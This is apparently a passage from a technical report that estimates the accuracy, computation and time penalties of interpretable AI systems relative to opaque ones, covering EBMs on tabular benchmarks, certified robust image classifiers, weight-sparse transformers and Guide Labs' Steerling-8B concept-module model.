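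In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets, kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, and trained 16 kinds of model on them. They tested most kinds with default settings and with 200 random alternatives. Their main measure is the Elo rating, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. With default settings, EBM and LightGBM nearly tied at 1202 and 1206, while CatBoost reached 1432. With tuning, and with predictions averaged over several versions of each model, LightGBM rose to 1532 and EBM to only 1292, a gap at which LightGBM should beat EBM about 80% of the time. The best neural network, RealMLP, reached 1569.

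Elo scores measure how often one method beats another, but not by how much. Erickson and colleagues also report how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset. On average, it was 14.4% lower than EBM's, 8.3% lower than LightGBM's and 6.4% lower than RealMLP's, all after tuning and averaging. Very roughly, this puts EBM's error 7% above LightGBM's and 9% above RealMLP's. EBM was also much faster to run, taking 0.20 seconds per 1,000 predictions, compared with 2.64 for LightGBM and 10.26 for RealMLP.

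The public leaderboard has changed since then. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a third-party copy from 2026, lists EBM at 1272, about 160 points below LightGBM instead of 240. The smaller gap is weak evidence that EBM's accuracy has moved closer to LightGBM's, because Elo ratings depend on which other models are included.

Other studies find almost no gap. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). On 24 real datasets, LightGBM averaged 0.9094 and EBM 0.9080, with XGBoost within 0.0001 of EBM. The raw ratio of EBM to LightGBM is 0.998, and the ratio above chance is 0.997. EBM put about 1.5% more pairs in the wrong order than LightGBM. On 16 synthetic datasets, EBM scored 0.9350 and the better of the two boosted-tree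 methods scored 0.9301. EBM has the best average rank across all 40 datasets, so which method wins depends on whether the synthetic data are included. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) also ranks EBM above XGBoost on a collection of regression tasks, where the model predicts a quantity.

Switching to a readable model can increase training time as well as reduce accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and finds that those explicitly designed to keep the model small and sparse take significantly longer to train.

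The leading opaque models are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that have already learned from many other tables and can make predictions on a new one without further training. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets and finds these networks ahead on small tables. Boosted trees and more conventional neural networks still win on very large tables, or when the model must handle a group it has never seen, such as a new hospital. EBM was not among the 11. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN averages 0.854 on 49 classification datasets and XGBoost averages 0.828. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that the newer TabPFN-3 beats CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan default datasets. If EBM is level with XGBoost, it may now trail the best opaque model on small tables by two or three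 points instead of a fraction of a point, but this is only a guess because it combines results from different datasets. On present evidence, Rudin's claim holds up well against boosted trees and less well against foundation models.

An EBM may also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that its learned functions are often too jagged to check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative is simple enough to audit because it adds up just 15 components, each a smooth hill or valley over two columns. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, its typical error was 66.0, a third higher than the 49.4 of an EBM with two-column functions. An EBM limited to single columns had an error of 99.8, presumably because the hour of the day affects rentals differently on working days and weekends, which a sum of single-column functions cannot express. On a diabetes dataset, Koike's simpler functions lowered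 AUC only from 0.831 to 0.824.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model in which each curve still depends on a single column, but a column can have different curves under different conditions. Across 24 datasets, the model closed a median of 37% of the gap between additive models and XGBoost in regression and 31% in classification.

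### Images with proved robustness

In image classification the gap is much larger. A change too small for a person to notice can alter the label an ordinary network gives a picture. A certified classifier comes with a proof that, for a given image, no change smaller than a stated size ε can change its answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the proof covers only stability, so a certified answer can still be wrong. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at size ε.

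One way to get such proofs is to limit how fast the network's outputs can change. If any change of size d in the image changes the outputs by at most L × d, the network is Lipschitz with constant L. If L is 1 and the winning label's score beats the runner-up's by a margin M, no change smaller than M/√2 can overturn the answer. A margin of 0.4, for example, guarantees the answer against any change of size up to 0.28. Checking this takes a single run of the network.

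The usual ε for these networks is 36/255, or about 0.14, where size means the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 is a standard test with ten classes of very small colour pictures. On one of those, 36/255 is less than one brightness step in 255 if the change is spread evenly over the whole picture. ImageNet, the larger standard test, has 1,000 classes. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report the following results, which are mostly better than those of earlier networks of this type:

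| Test | Size of change (ε) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

By 2022, ordinary networks first trained on much larger image collections reached about 99% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet. The certified network scored 57.0% on ImageNet, a raw ratio of 0.63, and made nearly five times as many errors. The networks are not matched pairs, and some of the difference comes from the extra images.

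On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy falls by 34 points, and on a further 16% of images the classifier gives the correct label but no proof that the label is stable. The penalty is therefore 34 points for someone who only wants correct labels for everyday pictures, and 50 for someone who may act only on certified labels.

The ordinary network does worse, though, when the score is certified accuracy. Randomized smoothing can be added to any classifier. It has the classifier label many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, which yields a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists one version that certifies 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images when the underlying network was trained on noisy images, but 10.2%, about what guessing would give, when it was trained normally. These figures can't be compared with those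 in the table because they measure the size of a change differently. The voting also takes a lot of computing time. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images took more than 1,500 hours of GPU time, or nearly two minutes per image.

### Why one gap is small and the other large

Differences in the data are part of the explanation. People chose the columns of a loan application because each one bears on the decision, and a model that adds up the effects of single columns and a few pairs of columns captures most of the predictive information in the table. An opaque model can improve on it only slightly. In an image, a single pixel means almost nothing, and the label depends on how thousands of pixels fit together.

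The two kinds of system also provide very different assurance. An EBM is limited in how it combines columns, but each curve can be as steep as needed to fit the data, so a tiny change in income could still flip a decision. A certified image classifier can combine pixels in ways nobody can read, but its outputs must never change quickly under any change to the image. This restriction is severe when two classes look alike, because the network has to keep a wide margin between pictures that differ only slightly.

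Requiring a finite Lipschitz constant also rules out some of the best available components. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention, the central operation in every transformer, has no such constant, and they know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of the older convolutional designs. More training data improves certified accuracy, which rose from 73.2% to 79.2% on CIFAR-10 when Hu and colleagues added synthetic images to the training set and kept the network the same size.

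The two cases differ in both data and assurance, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes to the gap. Researchers could find out by measuring the penalty again for tabular models that must be proven robust, or for image classifiers that only have to be readable.

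## Measuring the gap in extra computation

Unlike a benchmark score, computation has a true zero and equal steps, so a training run of 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations really is twice as large as one of 10²⁰. The compute-equivalent gap, G, is the number of times more training computation an analyzable system needs to perform as well as a trained network:

G = C_s / C_b

The gap G is C_s / C_b, where C_s is the analyzable system's training computation and C_b is the baseline's when both perform equally well. A G of 1 means there is no penalty, and a G of 3 means the analyzable system needs three times as much training computation for the same result. Performance usually means loss on held-out text.

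Researchers use the same kind of ratio to measure the benefit of new training techniques. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, defines a compute-equivalent gain of 2 as reaching the same loss with half the computation. In tests on a small version of GPT-2, three widely used techniques gave a combined gain of about 3.5. Josephson also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and every once in a while 10. A G of 2 would cancel one twofold gain, and a G of 1,000 would cancel three tenfold gains. Some techniques help only large models, so a ratio measured on small models may not hold for frontier models.

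G makes sense only for systems that learn. A rule-based planner may need no training computation, and a G of zero would leave out the years its programmers spent writing rules. If an analyzable system can't match the baseline at any budget, G is infinite.

### From a difference in loss to a ratio of budgets

The direct way to find G is to train both kinds of system at several budgets, plot loss against computation, and measure the horizontal distance between the two curves. Often researchers have trained only one pair, at the same budget, and know only that the analyzable model's loss is a few percent higher. They can still estimate G if they have a scaling law, which is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its training computation. The simplest form is

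L(C) = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to the baseline. Suppose both systems used budget C, the baseline reached loss L_b, and the analyzable system reached only L_s. The baseline could have reached L_s with some smaller budget, C′. Dividing the formula at C′ by the formula at C gives

L_s / L_b = (C / C′)^b

The analyzable system spent C to reach L_s, and the baseline would have spent C′, so C / C′ is G:

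G = (L_s / L_b)^(1/b)

Madsen and colleagues fitted a slope b of 0.060 to ordinary language models. At that slope, ten times more computation lowers the loss by only 13%, so closing even a small gap in loss takes much more computation. A 5% higher loss means a G of about 2.3, and a 10% higher loss means a G of about 4.9.

| Extra loss at the same budget | G if b = 0.050 | G if b = 0.060 | G if b = 0.070 |
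|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 8% | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

Kerce and Fox reported the losses of 2.5% and 8% for the milder and stricter versions of their divided transformer, respectively. If their small models followed a curve with a slope of 0.060, the milder version would need about 1.5 times the computation of an ordinary transformer and the stricter one about 3.6 times.

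The formula magnifies errors, so with b at 0.060, a 1% error in either loss changes G by about 18%. It also requires comparable losses, which means using the same held-out text, tokenization and method of calculating the loss for both.

If the two systems improve at different rates, G depends on the performance level used for the comparison. The formula uses the baseline's slope, so it gives G at the analyzable system's loss. Calculating how much more computation the analyzable system would need to reach the baseline's loss requires the analyzable system's own slope, and few people have trained enough analyzable models to fit one.

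At large budgets the simple formula can also be badly wrong, because it lets the loss fall towards zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so researchers often add a floor, L∞, that no amount of training can get below:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−c)

The gap G then becomes ((L_s − L∞) / (L_b − L∞))^(1/c). In an invented example, the floor L∞ is 1.8 and c is 0.2. When the baseline's loss is 2.6, a 5% higher loss gives a G of 2.1. When the baseline's loss has fallen to 2.0, the same 5% gives a G of 7.6, because it now equals half of the loss that training can still remove. The gap in computation can therefore grow even when the percentage gap in loss stays the same.

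### Extra computation when the system runs

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines a model's performance tax as T% if the model needs T% more computation in use to match the score of its unaligned version. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of this computation recurs every time the model runs. The same measure works for an analyzable system and its baseline.

Leike's examples use best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a person or program picks the best one. A model that always needs best-of-2 does twice the work, which is a tax of 100%. For a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks, Leike multiplies 4 by 10% and gets a tax of 40%. By his own definition, the tax should be 30%, because the original model would also have written one answer to each of those tasks and only three of the four are extra.

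Repeated attempts help only if the system sometimes succeeds and the user can recognise a good answer. Suppose a system solves 60% of tasks. If each attempt at any task has an independent 60% chance of success and a perfect checker picks out correct answers, two attempts raise the score to 84%. If the system always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, more attempts never raise the score, so the extra computation needed to reach a higher one is infinite. Real systems fall between these extremes, so evaluators have to measure how the score rises with the number of attempts.

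How large a gap people can tolerate depends on how much of the total cost it applies to. Leike gives the example of using AI to do the safety research for a new model. If that work would normally take 1% of the model's development cost, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold penalty could be acceptable there, although a 10% penalty might ruin a product in a competitive market.

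### Weight-sparse transformers

The weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues built at OpenAI have a very large G. In an ordinary, dense transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes part in many unrelated calculations. Gao and colleagues force most weights to be exactly zero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections and makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

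The researchers trained a network similar to GPT-2 on Python code that other OpenAI models had written. After each training step, the software kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share it kept usually fell steadily from 100% over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. The software also limited the neurons' activity, so about a quarter of the values passing through the network were nonzero at any time.

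To measure how readable the result was, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 or lower with the rest of the network frozen at its average activity. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At equal loss on ordinary text prediction, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense models'. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

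Gao and colleagues used one circuit to predict a failure before it happened. A model that has to close nested lists estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and mislead the model, and it did. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. This is evidence that reading a circuit can be useful, though only on a toy behaviour. A researcher needed about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and the team chose those three because they looked simple.

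The circuits also do not fully explain the model. Freezing the unused parts at their average is a weaker test than replacing them with any value they might normally take, and Gao and colleagues say their circuits do not fully pass the stricter test.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. With a slope of 0.060, a sparse model trained on the same budget as a dense one would have a loss 32% to 51% higher, though the slope for Python code may be different. Matching the models by ability seems fair because sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly.

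Part of the penalty comes from hardware. AI chips are designed to multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the other circuits. The nonzero weights of a sparse model are scattered at random positions, so the chip must either multiply blocks that are mostly zeros or skip the zeros using circuits that are 16 times slower. Gao and colleagues found that skipping is faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero.

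Training also requires a dense calculation, no matter how sparse the model becomes, because the software has to calculate an update for every weight, including those that are currently zero, to decide which weights to keep. The standard training algorithm also stores running averages for every weight, and the attempts to prune these averages made the models worse.

Better chips would help, but Gao and colleagues doubt they could close the gap. A chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to carry each weight separately to the right place, and this wiring takes up space that a chip for dense models can use for arithmetic circuits. The researchers therefore expect sparse models never to reach the frontier. If they are right, the chip industry's neglect of sparse networks explains only part of the penalty, since an industry that had always favoured them would face the same wiring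 problem.

Gao and colleagues still see considerable room to improve sparse models below the frontier. Many neurons in the present models are dead, meaning they never do anything useful, and better training could recover them. The researchers hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, to learn what kinds of circuit to look for in larger networks. They also suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between the two, on a narrow set of important behaviours such as deception. A developer would then keep the dense network and spend the extra computation on a sparse model only for those behaviours.

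### Steerling-8B and its leftover channel

A much smaller penalty appears in the work of Madsen and colleagues on Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights from the company Guide Labs. They attach a "concept module" between the transformer and the final layer, which turns the transformer's output into probabilities for each token. The module splits the transformer's output, a list of 4,096 numbers called h, into a sum:

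h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from 33,732 named concepts, such as "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine", which a separate network had used to label the training text. The second part, u, comes from another 101,196 concepts that the model discovers and that have no names in advance. The third, ε, contains everything the concepts fail to capture. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so an engineer can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score of each possible token. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any position.

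The leftover channel explains much of the low penalty. The three parts add up to h exactly, so the final layer receives all the information it would in an ordinary transformer. During training, Madsen and colleagues randomly drop some of the leftover and penalise the model when the discovered concepts fail to account for what the named ones miss. These measures encourage the model to send information through the concepts but don't guarantee that it will.

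Madsen and colleagues also tested a version without the channel, using a model of about 1.5 billion weights. Its loss was worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with the channel. Guessing would score 25%, so removing the channel eliminated nearly half of the score above chance. They kept the channel, partly because they did not know how the penalty would grow in larger models.

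By contrast, Guide Labs' earlier post *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the leftover channel from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results can be true if the channel matters mostly during training. But a developer who wants every prediction to pass through concepts from the beginning faces the larger penalty.

In the final version, the concept module accounts for about 88% of the contributions to the output, by absolute size. This figure includes the discovered concepts, so it doesn't mean that people have names for 88% of what drives a prediction.

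### The benchmark comparison

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Training computation, relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
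| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

The six averages have a mean of 57.8. Steerling-8B's score of 51.6 is about 11% lower, which roughly supports the company's claim of "within ∼10%". It is 23% lower than the best of the six.

The table doesn't support a bound on G, because a model that scores 90% as well with a tenth of the computation isn't necessarily efficient. LLaMA 3 used eight times more computation than LLaDA and scored slightly lower, so differences in data and method clearly outweigh differences in computation here.

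Steerling-8B beats LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B but scores ten points below LLaDA, which had about the same training budget as those two. This only partly supports Madsen and colleagues' claim that Steerling-8B is ahead of models trained on comparable budgets. Its lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B comes from school mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of word problems, it scores 44.4%, compared with 13.1% for LLaMA 2 and 17.4% for DeepSeek 7B. Without the two mathematics tests, Steerling-8B averages 61.8, and the other two each average about 64.

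Much of Steerling-8B's mathematics score comes from the choice of training data. After its main training, the model scored only 14.0% on GSM8K. Guide Labs then trained it on another 150 billion tokens, including far more mathematics and code, and the score tripled. LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, when developers used less of this material. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the concept module with several years of progress in choosing training data, and that progress favors Steerling-8B.

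### The matched runs

The scaling runs are better evidence because Madsen and colleagues trained matched models with and without the concept module. They did this for autoregressive language models, which write one token after another, as most chatbots do, and for diffusion language models, such as Steerling-8B, which fill in several hidden tokens at once. At each of four compute budgets, they trained models of four to six sizes and estimated the lowest attainable loss. They then fitted a scaling law to the four estimates.

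| | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets, in operations | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Slope b, autoregressive | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Slope b, diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 |
| Loss floor, autoregressive | 1.857 | 1.193 |
| Loss floor, diffusion | 2.658 | 1.942 |

The claim of a small fixed offset rests on these runs. Guide Labs had made the claim before, in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, where Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) called interpretability a "fixed tax" based on three model sizes. Their equation for the module has no leftover channel, but some of their measurements refer to one, so it isn't clear which version had the small penalty.

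The slopes with and without the module differ, whereas a fixed offset would make them equal. For autoregressive models, the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. Taken literally, the slopes imply that the penalty shrinks as the budget grows. An autoregressive model with the module that started 5% behind would catch up after about a 130-fold increase in budget and then pull ahead.

Madsen and colleagues do not believe this. The list of concepts stays the same size in every model, so the module makes up 89% of all the weights in the smallest one, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models waste much of their capacity on the module, so their losses are too high and the curve looks steeper than it is. The researchers moved the module's budgets upwards to reduce the problem, but they still warn that its slopes are probably too steep.

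This distortion also weakens the claim that the penalty doesn't grow. The waste shrinks as models get larger, which narrows the measured gap and could hide a real penalty that grows with scale. Four budgets are too few to separate the two effects.

The fitted floors are even odder. Both versions learn from the same text, so their irreducible loss should be roughly the same, but adding the module lowers the fitted floor from 1.857 to 1.193 in autoregressive models. It is hard to see how labelling a network's output could make the text itself more predictable. More likely, the small models' wasted capacity made the fitted floor unrealistically low.

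The fitted budgets also span a factor of only about 50, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, although Madsen and colleagues write of three orders of magnitude. Both versions have results over only about a tenfold range. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 250 times more than the largest fitted budget, but there is no otherwise identical model without the module to compare it with.

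The company used the small runs to forecast a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is close for such a long extrapolation, but a 4% error in loss corresponds to about a factor of two in computation, which may be as large as the penalty itself. The forecast was also based only on models with the module, so its accuracy shows that their progress is fairly predictable but not how an ordinary model would have done.

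### Can anyone read off a value of G?

The formula for G needs the losses of both versions at one budget. Madsen and colleagues plot these losses but do not list them, and they give the slopes of the fitted lines without the constants that set their height. For the diffusion model with the module, extending the simple formula to Steerling-8B's budget gives a loss of about 2.25, so with a slope of 0.072 the loss at 10²⁰ operations must be about 3.63. The twin without the module has no such published figure. G is about 2 if the twin's loss at that budget is 3.5 and about 6 if it is 3.3, though both would look like a small gap on a graph.

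So the runs don't give a reliable value of G, but they make a factor near the sparse models' 100 very unlikely. Publishing the numbers behind the graph would immediately give a value for small models. For a model of Steerling-8B's size, somebody would have to train the missing twin. Steerling-8B's main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, which many laboratories could afford.

G would also leave out the computation used to label the training text, but this is minor. The labelling network has about 0.6 billion weights and processed 1.5 trillion tokens, which took very roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, or 2–3% of the computation used to train Steerling-8B. Later models can use the same labels.

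Guide Labs has an interest in reporting a low number. It describes itself as a "product-focused research company" and, according to its *Our Blog*, introduced a product called Clarity eight days before the technical report came out. Still, the report includes plenty of unflattering results, such as the harm from closing the leftover channel and a long decline in two benchmark scores during training. The company has also released the model's weights, so outsiders can check the benchmark scores, but not the scaling runs.

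### Whether the labels describe what drives the output

A LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a more basic objection. Training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. If so, switching would not be worthwhile even at a G of 1, because the developer would gain no assurance.

The objection is wrong if taken literally, because the final layer adds up the concepts' contributions, so deleting one changes the scores by exactly the amount the engineer calculated. But a concept's name may not describe all the information it carries. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also holds hidden information about gender. An engineer could correctly calculate the effect of "sports" on a hiring recommendation without learning that gender had influenced it.

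Another language model rated how well a sample of concept names matched the words those concepts promote most, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. But after the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts in one test never became active when the researchers tried to switch them on, a failure they associate with rarer concepts. Control improved after they trained the model specifically to respond. These results weaken the objection, but they don't show that a concept's name fully explains why the model chose a word.

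### Why the two penalties differ so much

The sparse models and Steerling-8B provide different kinds of assurance. Sparsity restricts every calculation in the network, so a researcher can follow a simple behaviour from input to output. Steerling-8B's concept module leaves all 32 transformer layers unchanged and labels the last layer's output. An engineer can see that "risk" and "investing" contributed to a piece of financial advice, but not how the transformer's layers produced those concepts. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable to humans.

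The version of Steerling without a leftover channel is an intermediate case. It still has an opaque transformer, but every prediction must pass through the concepts, and this one extra restriction caused a large and lasting loss of performance. The penalty seems to depend heavily on how much of the network's information the restriction affects.

Assurance can't explain the whole difference, though. Part of the sparse models' factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from dead neurons and from chips that suit other designs, and better engineering could reduce that part without making the circuits harder to read. The concept module uses the same dense arithmetic as the rest of the transformer, so it has run efficiently on existing chips from the start.

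A model that shows which topics influenced an answer may need only a few times more computation than an ordinary neural network, or less. Being able to trace the mechanism behind the answer takes at least a hundred times more, and has so far been possible only for small models and simple behaviours. Neither kind of model comes with a proof about what it will or won't do.

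## Measuring the gap in years behind the frontier

Computation is a convenient unit for engineers, but people who say analyzable AI would come too late are worried about time. The lag is the time between when the best trained networks reached a performance level and when analyzable AI reaches it. On a plot of each side's best score so far against the date, the lag is the horizontal distance between the curves, and the benchmark gap is the vertical distance.

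### How to date a lag

Researchers have most often measured this kind of gap between open models and closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open model's lag as D − T, where D is the model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. By this rule, the open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind when it matched GPT-5.4.

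The same procedure works for analyzable AI:

1. Choose a test and a performance level before looking up any dates.
2. Find the first trained network that reached the level, and its release date.
3. Do the same for the first analyzable system.
4. Subtract, then repeat at several levels and report every result.

Measuring the lag at a single performance level can mislead because one unusually good release moves the date when that level is reached by months. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8–10 months when the questions are private but 4–6 months when they are public. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and builders of analyzable systems face the same temptation. The lag also varies by skill. In 2026 Epoch AI put open models four months behind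 on its combined index, while its *Open-weight models* page gives 6–7 months for cyber capabilities.

### When analyzable AI has never reached the level

If no analyzable system has reached the level, the evaluator knows only that the lag is longer than the time since the first neural network reached it.

Gao and colleagues are aiming for weight-sparse transformers as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in mid-2020. Nobody has reported a sparse model that good, so the lag at that level is already more than six years. The final lag could be seven years, or sparse models may never reach that level.

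A level that analyzable AI has not yet reached gives only a lower bound on the lag. Suppose analyzable AI reached one level a year after the frontier did and another after two years, and has still not reached a third after four. Averaging the first two gives a lag of 1.5 years, which is too short because it leaves out the hardest level. Counting the third as exactly four years also understates the lag. It is better to list all three and mark the last as "more than four". The bound also grows by a year every year until an analyzable system reaches the level, even if these systems are improving quickly.

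### From extra computation to years

Another way to estimate the lag is to combine the compute-equivalent gap, G, with r, the factor by which the training computation needed for a given level of performance falls each year.

Suppose a network needs 1,000 units of computation to reach some level today, and an analyzable system needs 100 times more, or 100,000. If r is 10, the analyzable system will need 10,000 units in a year and 1,000 in two years. It will then reach the level on the budget that the network needs now, two years late. In general, the lag is the time t at which r^t equals G:

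lag = ln G / ln r

The table applies this to the factor of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse models.

| Yearly gain in efficiency, r | Lag if G = 100 | Lag if G = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Multiplying G by ten adds only 2.1 years when r is 3, and one year when r is 10. So for a range of G this wide, uncertainty about r matters more than uncertainty about G.

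The formula also assumes that both sides spend the same fixed amount. If the developer of the analyzable system has a tenth of the money, the evaluator should multiply G by ten. If budgets grow, the lag is shorter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If r is 3, the total gain is 15-fold a year, and a G of 100 means a lag of 1.7 years instead of 4.2. This shorter lag requires spending on analyzable systems to grow fivefold a year too.

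If r is 3, the formula implies that GPT-3's original budget would have been enough to train an equally capable weight-sparse model by sometime between 2024 and 2026. Nobody seems to have spent that much on one, so the observed lag partly reflects how much developers have been willing to spend.

### Why estimates of r range from 3 to 60

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper, also led by Ho, that fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. The figure covers only pre-training.

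The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from later training stages. For each score on a combined index, the post fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training computation than any before them. The slope of the line gives r. An average over the score levels, weighted by judgement, gives about 60, the top of the post's main range, but the median level gives only 16. The post's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 200.

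Ho and colleagues tried the same method on their own index and got values from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. They called the method quite unreliable because they had so few models. Two models released close together can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation, according to an informal Epoch AI essay that reviews all these estimates. Extended over a year, that would be a gain of a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

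The essay's best guess for r is 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Statistical models avoid the absurd results, but they assume, for example, that every company has equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that this assumption alone could make an estimate up to nine times too high.

The estimates also measure different things. A developer who is catching up can train on the output of a stronger model, and researchers usually leave the stronger model's computation out of the total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation. Those savings are available only after somebody has built the teacher, so they speed up followers more than leaders. A lag measures how far behind a follower is, which is a reason to prefer the higher values of r. But those values apply only if the developer of analyzable AI is willing to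 train on the output of opaque models. Gao and colleagues trained on code that other OpenAI models had written, but a developer who wants assurance about what went into a system might refuse to do so.

### Whether analyzable AI inherits the gains

Every value of r describes progress in ordinary networks. The formula applies r to analyzable AI, so it assumes that each improvement in ordinary networks reduces the resources analyzable systems need by the same factor.

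*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some idea of which gains would carry over by comparing old and new designs at several compute budgets. At 2023 budgets, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from better balancing model size against the amount of training text. Of the dozens of smaller inventions, those that helped equally at every size contributed a factor of only 2.6 in total.

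Steerling-8B keeps the transformer intact, so it already benefits from the largest gain and will probably benefit from future improvements to transformers. A weight-sparse model is also a transformer, but it can't benefit much from improvements that depend on dense arithmetic. A hand-written planner benefits from neither kind of improvement. Better training data, which Epoch AI's essay describes as a major source of recent progress, should help any system that learns from data.

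If analyzable AI improves by a factor of s a year and networks improve by a larger factor r, analyzable AI's lag at the level networks have just reached is ln G / ln s years. With a G of 100, an r of 10 and an s of 2, the lag is 6.6 years, compared with 2 years if both improved tenfold a year. G also grows fivefold each year in this example, so the lag is 9 years for the level that networks reach a year later. If s is 1, analyzable AI never catches up without a larger budget.

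The gains also depend on scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ten years of progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold for a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ operations, which is an r of about 1.35. At that rate, a G of 100 means a lag of about 15 years. Most analyzable models are small, though few are that small, so using an r measured at the frontier probably underestimates their lag.

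### Dating Steerling-8B

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B on 23 February 2026. Madsen and colleagues report scores on seven benchmarks, which can be used to estimate how many years the model lags behind open models of similar size.

| Average score | First model in the comparison to reach it | Lag of Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 48.2 | LLaMA 2 7B, July 2023 | 31 months |
| 49.3 | DeepSeek 7B, November 2023 | 27 months |
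| 51.6 (Steerling-8B's own score) | Gemma 1 7B, February 2024 | 24 months |
| 60.4 | Gemma 1 7B, February 2024 | more than 27 months by June 2026 |

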